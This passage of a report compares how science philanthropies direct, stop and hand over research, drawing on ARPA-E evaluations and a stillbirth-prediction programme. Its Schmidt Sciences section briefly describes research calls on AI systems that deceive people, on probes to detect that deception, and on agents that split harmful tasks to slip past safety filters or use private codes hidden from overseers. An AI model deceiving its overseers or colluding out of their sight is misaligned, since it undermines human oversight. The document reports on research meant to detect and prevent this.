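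The third aim is to oversee AI systems that are more capable than people. Developers train models partly by rewarding good answers, which stops working once nobody can tell which answers are good. Researchers have suggested splitting a hard task into parts that a person can check, having two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, or using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Most of this work has been theoretical, but according to the agenda, models are now good enough to test these methods. This aim also covers the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

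Grantees could ask for money to buy computing time or for access to the funder's own machines. Schmidt Sciences also offered help from software engineers and credits for commercial models. This support matters because, according to the funder, university researchers in the field lack the resources to contribute effectively. Schmidt Sciences is less generous with overheads, allowing only 10%, slightly less than Moore.

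Schmidt Sciences planned to announce its decisions in the summer. By mid-November, the news on its home page, *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*, included the new AI2050 fellows and a $10 million award for AI in the humanities, but no awards from this call or the interpretability pilot. The page shows only selected news, so the funder may have chosen grantees without announcing them there.

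### Detecting deception

Interpretability researchers try to understand a model by examining its internal calculations, not just its answers. In the 2026 pilot, Schmidt Sciences asked whether such methods can detect when a language model is deceiving people and steer it away from doing so. It advertised the pilot on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

Schmidt Sciences defines deception as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best, so a model that simply gets a fact wrong is not being deceptive. One common detector is a probe, a small program that researchers train on a model's internal activity during honest and deceptive answers, then use to flag new deceptive answers. Schmidt Sciences calls this kind of probe the best current way to detect deception, but adds that no detector yet works for all kinds of deception.

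This call comes closer than the others to setting a goal that a programme could visibly miss. The new tools should outperform methods that have no access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. If a second model could catch just as many deceptive answers by reading the conversation, looking inside the first model would have added nothing, and the tool would clearly have failed. The funder also invites negative results showing that ordinary retraining consistently beats steering methods based on interpretability.

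Such a comparison is hard to score because researchers need to know which answers were deceptive. Under this definition, that depends on what the model internally represents, which is what the tool is meant to detect. In simple cases, researchers can avoid this problem by instructing a model to lie, but a detector that catches instructed lies may miss other kinds.

An earlier plan dealt with this problem better. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a competition between red teams and blue teams, in which blue teams would have to find deceptive behaviours they did not know about in advance. If the red teams had built those behaviours into the models, they could check the blue teams' answers. IARPA's tournaments work on a similar principle. The 2026 call does not mention the competition, and it is unclear whether Schmidt Sciences held it.

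The pilot also has a decision point, which is unusual in this portfolio. Schmidt Sciences says that signs of "meaningful progress" may unlock a much larger investment. This resembles a go/no-go milestone for a whole line of research, but the funder has not said what would count as meaningful. It could easily do so by stating, before the first results arrive, how far a tool must outperform the outside methods, and on which models.

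### Safety among many agents

The third call is about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for research on what happens when millions of agents from different organisations interact. Google DeepMind and Schmidt Sciences are running the call with the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, and ARIA, which has its own directed AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, is supporting the call.

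Testing each agent separately can miss dangers that come from a group. Agents could split a harmful task into parts that each look innocent, so that no single agent's safety filter reacts, or they could develop a private code that their human overseers don't notice. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* divides the research into four areas:

- Realistic test environments in which many agents can interact safely.
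- The science of how abilities and failures arise in groups of agents.
- Stress tests of the systems that agents use to identify themselves, build reputations and make commitments.
- Ways to detect, trace and control harmful group behaviour.

The partners call the lack of realistic test environments the first major bottleneck, because progress in the other areas is hard to compare without them. Yet they invited proposals in all four areas at once, for grants that last only one or two years, according to University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*. A team working on collusion could therefore finish before another team has built a suitable environment for testing its method. A DARPA manager would probably have paid for the environments first and required every team to use them. The partners instead encourage teams to collaborate and to ask for the environments they need. That might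 be enough for a small programme, since $10 million would pay for only ten of the largest grants, or about 33 of $300,000.

The call excludes classic game-theory exercises unless the team has a credible way of extending its results to realistic agents. It also excludes solutions that need one overseer in charge of every agent, because the situation the partners have in mind has no such overseer. These exclusions are probably more useful to applicants than the list of topics, which applicants are free to depart from.

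### Who sets the direction

Schmidt Sciences bases its AI safety programmes on a written agenda, whereas at DARPA one manager writes the goal and is responsible for the programme. Staff wrote the agenda with help from experts in universities, industry and nonprofits. It covers priorities for 2026 only, so that staff can revise it as the field changes. Staff and outside reviewers judge the proposals. Michael Belinsky, a director in the funder's AI institute, led the first safety round, but nothing in the calls for proposals gives one person a DARPA manager's authority.

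Temporary staff help to shape new programmes at Schmidt Sciences. Its job advertisement *AI Institute Fellow in Residence* offers recent PhD graduates posts of 12 to 18 months, split between their own research and tasks such as exploring new grant programmes. The fellows are junior and report to the institute's director, so they differ a good deal from the temporary managers of the ARPA model.

For the multi-agent call, the partners drew on three papers, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. These organisations know the subject well, but relying on their papers meant that the funders were asking others to develop ideas the funders already held. A researcher who thought the approach mistaken would have had trouble getting a grant. The partners excluded work on unequal access to agents and the concentration of power, which they considered a separate agenda.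 That is reasonable for a technical programme, and there is no sign that Google asked for this exclusion, but Google would be an awkward partner for research on that subject.

### Stopping and combining projects

Schmidt Sciences comes closest to a DARPA manager's methods in the third aim of its agenda. It says it is considering grouping projects on oversight to speed up progress, which could let staff turn separate proposals into something closer to a single programme. It also prefers joint proposals from several laboratories and expects to pay for shared computing and meetings.

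Schmidt Sciences has said much less about stopping projects. None of the three calls describes a go/no-go milestone. Grantees in the interpretability pilot will write interim and final reports and meet programme officers, but Schmidt Sciences says the meetings are "not evaluative" and are meant to help it understand the effect of its funding. The grant agreements may contain terms for ending a project early, but Schmidt Sciences probably does not plan to use them often, since it tells grantees that the meetings are not evaluations.

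Each grant has an end date, but the safety programme as a whole does not seem to have one. Schmidt Sciences also hasn't published lists of outcomes like Moore's for 2015 and 2019, which staff could use to judge when to move on.

The 2026 agenda itself cannot fail, because it consists of questions. Some of its requirements cannot be tested, such as the one that oversight methods "scale indefinitely" as AI systems pull further ahead of people, which no three-year project could show. Other parts would be easy to test. A team working on forecasting could publish its predictions about how a new model will misbehave before the model is released, and then check them. Schmidt Sciences does ask individual applicants for something similar, warning that a proposal is unlikely to succeed unless it states what would happen if the project worked and what anyone would learn if it failed. This is close to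 the last of Heilmeier's questions, about exams, but Schmidt Sciences sets no date for a test and does not require one.

### Who will use the results

The most likely users are the companies that build frontier models, since a new way of training or testing them helps only if a developer adopts it. Government bodies that test models could also use better measurements. But neither the agenda nor the calls name a user who has committed to using the results. In 2022, a respondent to Dugan and Gabriel asked who the buyers would be under the ARPA model, and that question is just as open here.

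Schmidt Sciences has at least kept close to AI companies. OpenAI supported the first round, and Google DeepMind helped to design the multi-agent call. Both therefore have some reason to follow the work, although neither has committed to using it. The other two calls do not list companies among eligible applicants, so most grantees will have no say in how developers train frontier models. Leap and DARPA, by contrast, fund companies as well as universities.

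Schmidt Sciences also funds programmes that others direct. One is the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies supported. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund at first, but announced in June 2025 that the institute was closing. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the forum, which those four companies founded, has managed the fund directly since then and will spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks. Developers are more likely to use research they have chosen themselves, but the research is less independent because they have little reason to choose projects that might embarrass them.

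Schmidt Sciences also backs the Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the British government's AI Security Institute. ARIA, Anthropic and others were fellow backers when the project started in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The institute has since named the first 60 grantees and raised the total to £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the new partners. Because the institute tests frontier models, it could use the research itself. Two of the four advisers that Schmidt Sciences named for the project, Bengio and Kolter, have also received money from Schmidt Sciences. This is hard to avoid in such a small field, but marine microbiologists complained about the same kind of overlap at the Moore Foundation.

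### Grants or contracts

Staff, grantees and critics do not seem to have publicly debated the choice of grants over contracts. Staff have talked instead about the shortage of money. In the first announcement, Belinsky said that philanthropy, companies and governments were all underfunding the science of AI safety, and Stu Feldman, the organisation's president, called the programme "a movement to energize the scientific community into action". A funder that wants to draw more scientists into a field has good reason to make many modest grants on easy terms. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*, Kolter, a grantee, welcomed the chance to work on fundamental problems but did not discuss the grant's terms.

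When he joined the Alignment Project's advisory board, he said a great deal of research was still needed to make the field's objectives concrete. This is the best argument for grants, because a contract with milestones needs a measure that both sides trust. AI safety has few such measures, which is why the 2026 agenda has its second aim. If a manager stopped projects that scored low on today's tests, the surviving teams would be those that had learned to do well on the tests, the same failure described as a risk for AI models in the agenda. Scott O'Neill's mosquito project shows that a milestone can also be wrong from the start.

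The best argument on the other side is that AI models change quickly. A three-year project that starts at the end of 2026 will finish at the end of 2029, after developers have replaced the leading models several times. A method that works on a model from 2026 may fail on one from 2027, and without a review a team could spend two more years improving it. Each year, staff could ask every team to repeat its main experiment on a newer model that did not exist when the team wrote its proposal. Each team would use its own measure of success, so nobody would need to agree on what safety means.

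Whether a team should lose its funding after a bad result is a separate question. Grantees have less reason to hide problems from a programme officer who is not judging them, and staff who hear about problems early can help solve them. Schmidt Sciences could keep most of that honesty by using the yearly result to decide whether a team should change its method, and ending a grant only when the team has no new method to propose.

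## How the six funders compare

The table compares the six funders on the five features of the ARPA model. It also lists the size and length of their programmes and any outside evaluations. The Gates column covers only the first round of Grand Challenges in Global Health, and the Schmidt Sciences column covers only its AI safety programmes.

| | Wellcome Leap | Gates Foundation | Moore Foundation | Simons Foundation | Speculative Technologies | Schmidt Sciences |
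|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds direction | Programme director | A board set the challenges; staff and panels chose projects | Staff pick the field, scientists pick the questions | A scientist on the funded team | Programme manager, within limits set by donors | Staff, through a written agenda |
| Testable goal | Often, but not always | Partly: clear obstacles, few thresholds | Rarely in basic science | Depends on the team's question | Public aims have no numbers | Rarely; the deception pilot comes closest |
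| Stops projects | Has the right; publishes no count | Did not renew many grants after five years | Closes whole initiatives | Reviews at year four | Decides after a nine-month design period | No go/no-go milestones in its calls |
| Deadline | Yes | Yes, for each grant | Yes, but it moves | Yes, around year seven | Yes | For each grant, not for the programme |
| Committed user | None known | None; teams wrote access plans | None; other scientists use the results | None; fusion start-ups came later | None known | None; AI companies support some calls |
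| Typical size | About $50M | $458M over 45 grants | $185M to over $250M | Up to $2M a year | Unclear | $10M for the first round |
| Length | About three years | Up to five years | 13 to 17 years | Four years, plus up to three | Five years | One to three years a grant |
| Outside evaluation | None known | None; published its own case studies | Yes, for both large science initiatives | None known | Proposed for its course | None known |

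As far as the public record shows, nobody had committed to buy or use the results of any of these programmes before work began. All six funders put end dates on their grants. They differ most in who sets the direction of the research and what happens to failing projects.

Of the six funders, only Leap combines a manager with numerical goals, contracts it can end and a fixed deadline. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) argues that such features should be used together because the parts of the ARPA model support one another. With only one such case, this comparison can't test the idea, which the paper says researchers have yet to explore.

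Funders with bigger budgets have not had better results either. The Simons Foundation's stellarator work cost about $2 million a year, and companies are using the designs. Bonvillian argued in his 2022 reply in Issues in Science and Technology that ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, had made important progress on a tenth of DARPA's budget. Leap spends less than half of what ARPA-E does. Leap's small size could still be a handicap, but the six cases offer no evidence that it is.

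### Direction and results

Tighter direction has not been associated with better results so far. The two clearest practical successes, the *Wolbachia* mosquitoes and the stellarator designs, came from loosely directed work. Scott O'Neill's team changed its method halfway through, and the stellarator group had no programme manager at all. Leap directs its teams more tightly than the other funders do and has not yet produced a comparable success.

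This comparison is unfair to Leap, whose earliest projects began in 2021. The Gates programme, Grand Challenges, made its first grants in 2005, and five years later O'Neill's mosquitoes had not reached their first field test. At Leap's present age, Grand Challenges had no more visible results than Leap has now.

Funders also choose a method to suit their subject. Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model needs a mission with measurable goals. They consider the US government's BRAIN Initiative a poor fit because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain. By this rule, the Simons Foundation was right not to put a manager in charge of research on black holes. Any difference in usable results between that research and Leap's may be due to the subject rather than the funding method.

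### Who admitted missed goals

Gates was the most open about falling short, using the word "naive" in his 2014 assessment. One of the losing Q4Bio teams, not Leap, confirmed that nobody had won the grand prize. At Simons, John Preskill, a member of the It from Qubit collaboration, said the collaboration's main questions remained open.

Moore's outside evaluators criticised both of its large science initiatives in public reports, but Moore's list of closed programmes omits the result of its work on diagnostic errors. Speculative Technologies publishes its lessons each year, including its trouble raising money. Schmidt Sciences has had little to admit, because its safety programmes are young and its agenda includes no goal that it could fail to meet.

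Bonvillian wrote that governments always have trouble with failure, and asked whether philanthropy could do better. Gates's philanthropy did, because nobody could cut off his money. Leap is closer to a government agency. It will need another award from the Wellcome Trust to continue at its present size after 2030, so admitting failure could be riskier for Leap than it was for Gates.

Counting how often funders admit missing a target would also penalise the wrong ones. Leap's missed target in Q4Bio is visible only because Leap wrote it down in 2023. A funder with vague goals never has to admit missing one, however poor its results.

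### What six cases can't show

Even if all six funders had been completely candid, comparing them could not show that one way of directing research works better than another. They work in different fields. They choose their own goals, so any of them could raise its success rate by aiming lower. All six are still operating, so the comparison leaves out any similar funder that closed after poor results. None appears to have published a comparison between the teams it funded and similar teams it turned down.

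Luck also has a large effect on a funder's results. Azoulay and colleagues note that the returns to innovation are so uneven that one success can justify many failures, while formal evaluations mostly count early outputs such as patents and papers. Suppose each project has a one in fifty chance of a major success. A funder with 45 projects, as in the first round of Grand Challenges, would have a 40% chance of seeing no major success. A funder twice as good at choosing projects would still have a 16% chance of seeing none. The better funder could easily look worse, and it might take fifteen years to learn which projects had succeeded.

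### Outside, public and self-reported evidence

Moore has the best evidence of the six funders because it paid an outside evaluator, Science-Metrix, to assess its marine microbiology programme. Science-Metrix drew four conclusions and based four recommendations on them, which the foundation used when deciding whether to continue the programme. The foundation kept some influence over the evaluation, since its own evaluation staff approved the framework that Science-Metrix used.

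Gates had paid for the programme, so his criticism went against his own interest and is more believable than praise would have been. Leap's own reports are mostly favourable, so the same reasoning makes them less believable. They may well be accurate, but a reader can't tell whether they are selective.

RTI came closest to having a comparison group by interviewing applicants Moore had turned down, but interviews are better evidence of what people think of a programme than of its effects.

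### Ratings, milestones and terminations at ARPA-E

ARPA-E has operated on the DARPA model since 2009 and has let researchers examine its internal records. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), by a committee of outside experts, used consultants' analysis of anonymised data on every proposal and on 234 projects that had finished by the end of 2015.

ARPA-E's program directors meet each team every quarter and rate its project green, yellow or red. Green means that the project is on track, yellow that it has missed milestones but can recover, and red that it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover. Of these quarterly ratings, 55% were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. About a third of red projects had a better rating in the next quarter.

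ARPA-E's managers ended 25 projects early. The committee gives two different totals for completed projects, 440 and 234, so the share was about 6% or 11%. Managers changed projects much more often than they ended them. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the true share of changed projects must be higher, because the database did not record changes to targets or dates. The average project also gained half a year and $0.2 million, on an average award of $2.3 million. So close management at ARPA-E mostly meant giving teams more time and revised targets, and ending projects only as a last resort. None of the six foundations publishes figures like these.

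The committee found that ARPA-E projects that changed manager were no more likely to end early or finish on a red rating, even after the analysts allowed for the type of organisation, the size of the award and the planned length. About 70% of projects changed manager at least once, since managers usually served three years. This should reassure small funders, but ARPA-E has technical contractors who help with the handover, and a foundation with ten employees may not.

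These figures show that managers used their powers, but they don't measure how well. Using the same agency's records, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold ‘em* that managers changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that managers had cut were also less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. Managers probably cut the weaker projects, as a funder would want, but a cut also disrupts a team's work, which could produce the same pattern.

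### Overruling the reviewers

ARPA-E also offers a rare test of DARPA's habit of overruling experts. Outside reviewers, usually about three per proposal, score the applications, but the manager chooses the winners, subject to the agency director's approval. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) used these scores to identify which projects would have won if the scores had decided. For each call, they selected as many top-scoring proposals as there were actual winners. In a 2010 battery programme, for example, 74 teams applied and nine won, so they selected the nine proposals with the highest scores.

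Of 165 finished projects, 55% had come from below the line. Among proposals with the same average score, managers tended to prefer those that reviewers disagreed about, especially if one reviewer had rated the proposal highly. They also favoured proposals that reviewers had called "creative".

Projects that managers funded despite low reviewer scores did about as well as the others at producing papers, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. That is encouraging for the ARPA model, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. About 45% of all the projects produced a paper. Within the study's margins of error, overruling the reviewers could have lowered that chance by as much as 20 percentage points or raised it by as much as 9. Goldstein and Kearney also could not see what became of the high-scoring proposals that managers rejected, so they could not compare those with the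 projects managers chose.

### A comparison group

Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, compared 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E money in 2010 with three other groups: start-ups that ARPA-E had turned down but publicly described as promising, start-ups with money from another Energy Department office, and other American clean-energy start-ups. They ran the analysis on the full sample of 1,287 companies and again on 238 companies matched by age, field, and whether they already had patents or venture capital.

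After 2010, the companies ARPA-E funded filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. Rejected applicants had no such advantage, so the difference isn't simply due to inventive companies applying to ARPA-E. Companies funded by the other office didn't have it either, so public money alone doesn't explain it.

The ARPA-E companies were no better than similar firms at surviving, being bought, going public or raising venture capital. The estimate for venture capital ranged from 0.7 to 5.1 times what similar firms raised, so the study could have missed a large benefit. The companies did better than rejected applicants, who raised only about a tenth as much as other clean-energy start-ups. An ARPA-E spokesperson objected in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* that the study left out start-ups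 that grew from university research the agency had funded.

Goldstein and colleagues could not tell whether ARPA-E had made its companies more inventive or had picked companies that would have been inventive anyway. Before the award, 56% of the winners had venture capital, compared with 18% of the rejected companies. The study adjusted for this difference, but ARPA-E's managers may have spotted other strengths that no database records. Patents are also a proxy for invention. ARPA-E celebrates them and its managers can end an award, so companies had a reason to file more patents even if they were not inventing more.

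Much of this research comes from the same few people. Goldstein and Kearney did the data analysis for the National Academies, and two of their co-authors on the 2018 paper sat on the committee. Kearney discloses that he also invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. Their findings on ARPA-E are mostly favourable, so a check by researchers without these ties would be useful.

Even so, no foundation in the table has produced evidence this good, and most of them could use the same method. A funder can let its managers choose freely and still ask outside reviewers for scores, keep them, and look up every applicant five and ten years later. Schmidt Sciences already uses outside reviewers, so it would only need to add the follow-up. Leap could avoid any delay by asking for scores after it had picked its teams, as long as the reviewers did not know which teams had won.

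## What happens to results when a programme ends

A team can meet its milestones and, like ARPA-E's start-ups, file many patents, yet still produce results that nobody uses. Foundations have a harder time getting results adopted because, unlike DARPA, they have no Defense Department to buy them.

In a 2022 reply to Dugan and Gabriel in *Issues in Science and Technology*, a former Google and Sun Microsystems executive, almost certainly Eric Schmidt, asked what would replace Defense Department purchasing for other ARPAs. He also mentions working at Xerox PARC, and the World Economic Forum's short biography *Eric Schmidt* lists all three employers.

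Dugan and Gabriel give a partial answer in the article that prompted his letter, where they argue that a demonstration on a convincing scale "is what changes minds". That is probably true of scientists and investors, but a health ministry can be convinced and still lack the money to buy a product or the staff to use it.

### How mRNA vaccines found a buyer

DARPA began its mRNA vaccine programme in 2010, the year after the H1N1 flu pandemic, when many scientists said there was no evidence that the idea would work. Moderna, one of the companies it funded, had only a handful of people. DARPA also paid other teams to work on delivering the vaccine into the body and producing it in quantity before it knew whether the basic idea worked.

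Moderna then spent most of a decade developing the technology, largely with investors' money, and had no product on the market until American regulators authorised its Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020. By then the US government had promised, through a programme called Operation Warp Speed, to buy hundreds of millions of doses from Pfizer and Moderna. Schmidt's letter calls this an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, on agreed terms, if it meets a set standard. In its pure form, this kind of demand pull leaves the developer with the risk that the product will fail but removes the risk that it will succeed and find no customers.

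Dugan and Gabriel, who ran DARPA in 2010, give it much of the credit for Moderna's vaccine. Others also have a claim, including Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in medicine for earlier university research that made mRNA vaccines practical. DARPA took an early risk that few others would. But the vaccine needed money from three sources over ten years, and DARPA's programme was only one of them. The government promised to buy doses only because a pandemic had started. Without Covid-19, Moderna might have waited much longer for a buyer.

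Foundations can join such commitments without funding them entirely. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia. The foundation's share was $50 million. Companies had already nearly finished developing those vaccines, so the commitment probably did more to increase the supply than to prompt new ones.

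### From In Utero to Uzima

Wellcome Leap's stillbirth programme, In Utero, is the best example for tracing what happens after a philanthropic programme ends. Leap launched it in 2022 with $50 million and appointed Sarah Stock, an Edinburgh obstetrician, to direct it. It aimed to measure and predict fetal development accurately enough to halve stillbirth rates "without increasing provider-initiated delivery".

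That last condition is there because doctors can lower the stillbirth rate by delivering more babies early. Wellcome Leap's *In Utero* page cites an estimate that more than a thousand women must be induced or have a Caesarean at 39 weeks to prevent one stillbirth. Early birth may also harm some children in the long term. A goal that counted only stillbirths would have rewarded teams for increasing early deliveries despite these harms.

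The page lists 19 lead researchers, at institutions including Cambridge, Yale and Makerere University in Uganda, but no health service that planned to use their tools.

In January 2026 Medicines360 (2026), a San Francisco organisation that develops women's health products, announced that it had bought worldwide licences to two of the results. One is a set of markers in the mother's blood, found at Cambridge, and the other is a way of photographing the retina, developed at Edinburgh. Both are meant to predict complications linked to about half of all stillbirths. Three days later Wellcome Leap (2026) announced a partnership with Medicines360 and said the two were looking for more funders.

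Medicines360 planned to start a clinical trial that summer, according to MedCity News (2026), an American health business site. The trial would follow first pregnancies through all three trimesters, beginning in Britain and the United States. First pregnancies are a sensible place to start, because a new test has the most to add when doctors have no earlier births to go on. In later pregnancies, doctors can ask about previous stillbirths. *Study links previous stillbirth to threefold risk of losing another baby*, an article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, reported that among 5,700 women in Kenya, Mozambique and The Gambia, those who had had a stillbirth had more than three times the risk of another. Medicines360 does not appear to have announced that the trial has begun.

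More money came in October, when the Gates Foundation and Leap launched Uzima, a joint $100 million stillbirth programme. It aims to show that stillbirth rates can fall by half within a decade "across select countries" (Wellcome Leap, 2026). The partners want to choose a first package of tools by early 2027, drawing on In Utero and on the Gates Foundation's own maternal health work. The package may include retinal imaging, AI-assisted ultrasound, sensors for use during labour and software that helps health workers make decisions.

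Anita Zaidi of the Gates Foundation said at the launch that $100 million is "not going to be enough to scale" (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *New $100 Million Initiative To Halve Stillbirth Deaths*). So after four years, the results have a developer and a second funder but still no buyer.

### What the tools can do so far

No regulator has approved either tool that Medicines360 licensed. The strongest published evidence concerns isthmin-2, a protein that the placenta makes. In September 2026 Gordon Smith's group at Cambridge, which also led the In Utero work on blood markers, tested 2,904 proteins and reported that a low level of isthmin-2 at about 12 weeks of pregnancy was the best early warning of a higher risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in the mother's blood pressure, or of poor growth in the baby.

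According to LabMedica's *New Blood Biomarker Predicts May Predict Preeclampsia and Fetal Growth Restriction*, the researchers compared more than 200 affected pregnancies with more than 200 healthy ones, then confirmed the result in a Swedish group. *Isthmin-2 is a first-trimester predictor of preeclampsia and fetal growth restriction* reports that isthmin-2 also predicted complications better than any of five existing placental markers in the same samples. It is unclear whether isthmin-2 is among the markers that Medicines360 licensed.

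The timing of the test could be a problem. The difference in levels between affected and healthy pregnancies was largest at 12 weeks and had disappeared by 28. At 36 weeks it had reversed, with higher levels in the women with complications. A clinic would need to test women early and know how many weeks pregnant they were. In places where many women first see a midwife late in pregnancy, or where nobody can date the pregnancy by ultrasound, a test that works well in the laboratory could perform badly.

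Sands, a British stillbirth charity, says In Utero's blood tests and scans could show which women are most likely to develop serious conditions "with greater than 80 percent accuracy", as early as 12 weeks. Stock is a trustee of Sands, so this isn't an independent view, and the figure means little without a definition of accuracy. If 6% of women develop pre-eclampsia (the usual range is 5% to 8%), a test that always came back negative would be right 94% of the time.

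A useful test has to find the women at risk without alarming too many others. If it correctly identified 80% of the women who would develop pre-eclampsia and 80% of those who would not, out of 1,000 women it would catch 48 of the 60 future cases and raise 188 false alarms. Only about one in five women with a positive result would develop the condition.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what doctors do in response. Guidelines already recommend low-dose aspirin for women with known risk factors for pre-eclampsia. Because aspirin is cheap and fairly safe, doctors can accept many false alarms at 12 weeks, but far fewer at 36 weeks, when the main option is to deliver the baby early.

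There is less evidence for retinal imaging. Medicines360 describes what the technology "aims to detect" but gives no figure for how often it succeeds. Changes in the eye's small blood vessels could plausibly reflect changes elsewhere in the body, and a camera would suit clinics without a laboratory.

Two other In Utero teams were at Leap's January showcase. Maternitec is building a wearable device that tracks the baby's movements, and SADIE uses ultrasound to estimate how much oxygen the baby is getting. Up to 55% of mothers whose babies are stillborn report less movement in the week before the death, so movement is worth measuring. But attempts to prevent stillbirths by asking women to report reduced movement have failed, including in a large randomised trial whose 2018 paper Stock co-wrote. Leap hopes that frequent, objective measurements will do better than a mother's impression. It describes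 Maternitec's device as "providing reassurance now", with early warning to come later. This order is worrying, because false reassurance could stop a woman from going to hospital when she should.

### From a warning to a living baby

Predicting a complication saves lives only if it leads to a treatment that works, and for some complications there may not be one yet. *Updating unanswered questions for stillbirth research*, a 2026 list of British research priorities, still has as its top priority how to detect, prevent and treat problems with the placenta.

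Researchers at Cambridge have designed a trial to test whether telling women they are at high risk improves outcomes. According to its entry in ISRCTN, a public registry of trials, they planned to identify women at high risk at 36 weeks and randomly assign half to learn the result, so that they could choose treatment, mainly early induction. The other half would have routine care without being told. If the women who knew did no better, the test would be useless however well it predicted risk. The main endpoint is whether the mother develops pre-eclampsia or the baby grows poorly, probably because stillbirths are too rare to compare in a study of this size. Early induction is also the treatment that In Utero was supposed not to increase.

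Timing also limits the benefit. More than 40% of stillbirths happen during labour, and in Africa nearly half do. If tests earlier in pregnancy prevented none of the stillbirths during labour, they would have to prevent more than four in five of the rest to halve the total. The real requirement is a little lower, because some women warned early would plan a hospital birth and avoid a stillbirth during labour. Uzima is right to include labour monitors in its package, but a monitor that detects distress helps only if someone nearby can perform a Caesarean quickly. When Leap wrote in 2022 that earlier detection could halve stillbirths, it assumed "timely and safe delivery", which In Utero did not pay for.

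The size of the remaining trials depends heavily on where they are run. The study of three African countries found 29.2 stillbirths per 1,000 births. At that rate, a trial that assigned individual women at random would need about 3,200 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the stillbirth rate, or about 24,000 to detect a drop of one fifth. In the United States, where about one birth in 150 is a stillbirth, the same trials would need about 14,000 and more than 100,000 women. By comparison, the American company Natera plans to enrol up to 7,500 women to evaluate its own early blood test for pre-eclampsia, which is far more common than stillbirth.

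Uzima's partner countries could get a clear answer on whether the tools reduce stillbirths by introducing them clinic by clinic, in random order, and comparing those clinics with the ones still waiting. Without that comparison, the programme could look successful in a country where the stillbirth rate was already falling. Uzima's partners have not yet said how they will measure the change, and they should decide this before they choose the countries.

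### Ways to close the gap

DARPA and the intelligence agencies have the best record of handing results over to users, and they did it by involving those users from the start. For example, soldiers told a DARPA manager which blast sensor they would wear. But those users belonged to the same government as the funder, while a foundation has to persuade outside organisations. The Gates Foundation found that inventors' own plans for access did little to change how health ministries ran their vaccine supply chains.

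Uzima is inviting health ministers to help shape the programme, which is better than presenting them with a finished product. Ghana's minister, Kwabena Mintah Akandoh, said at the launch that governments should not do less for their people when outside money declines. His statement is encouraging, but it doesn't commit Ghana to buying tests. The partners could ask each ministry to put in writing the price and accuracy at which it would buy a test, and how many it would need.

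With those numbers, a group of funders could turn demand into a purchase commitment. Such commitments have a good record with vaccines, where the product is easy to specify and most of a population needs it. They work less well when the funder doesn't know exactly what it wants. If the Gates Foundation had promised in 2005 to buy any vaccine that needed no refrigerator, it could have paid for several successful vaccines while clinics still needed all their refrigerators. A buyer of pregnancy tests would have to specify the week of pregnancy, the acceptable rates of missed cases and false alarms, and the conditions in the clinic.

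Spin-out companies are the most visible route in Leap's showcase, which had a dedicated email address for people interested in "transitions". Companies need customers, so they have a reason to finish a product, while a university lab may have no such reason. The stellarator start-ups that picked up the Simons Foundation's work are an example. But companies sell where people can pay. The Preeclampsia Foundation (2026), an American charity, noted in February that two companies already had US clearance for blood tests that help to manage pre-eclampsia, but only in hospital patients. Nearly half of stillbirths happen in sub-Saharan Africa, where a company has much less to gain. Licensing the In Utero results to Medicines360, which says it wants tests that work in rural areas, should reduce this problem, though Medicines360 will also begin in Britain and America.

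A follow-on programme is the simplest option, because the funder already knows the teams. DARPA used it to develop computer networks over two decades, and Leap has used or planned it for the infant gut, quantum computing and now stillbirth. It can also delay someone else's decision on whether the results are worth paying for. The Gates Foundation's $50 million makes Uzima more convincing than a renewal by Leap alone would be, because an outside funder has looked at the tools and added its own money. But some of the tools come from the Gates Foundation's own programme, so both partners will be choosing among inventions they helped to pay for.

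Sometimes the most useful result is a collection of data or samples. The isthmin-2 discovery came partly from blood that Cambridge researchers had collected in a study about a decade before In Utero began. Someone had to keep those samples frozen and linked to their medical records. The Moore Foundation paid Woods Hole to keep its marine microbe data usable for more than two years, and Leap could do the same for In Utero's 19 teams at a small fraction of the $50 million. Preserving the data would help other researchers, including those working on failed ideas, but data alone will not get a test into a clinic.

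All of these routes are easier if the funder starts early. DARPA's mRNA programme worked on production and delivery from the beginning. In Utero seems to have left more of this work until late. Near the end, Sands and the programme met regulators, policymakers and doctors to discuss what adoption in Britain would require. Sands says that Stock is now leading work to turn the most promising technologies into products. Keeping a programme's director on after the research money ends is a good idea, because the director knows which results are solid, but few funders seem to have tried it.

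The same meeting would have been more useful in 2022. Regulators could have told the teams what evidence they would require, and African health officials could have said when in pregnancy most women first come to a clinic. If that was at 20 weeks or later, Leap could have asked the blood-marker teams to look for signals that last longer.

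## Why health programmes are an imperfect guide for AI safety

Most of the evidence from the six funders comes from medicine and biology. AI safety differs from these fields in what researchers can measure, how fast the subject changes, who controls access to it and who might use the results. Some of these differences favour AI safety.

### Harm that nobody observes

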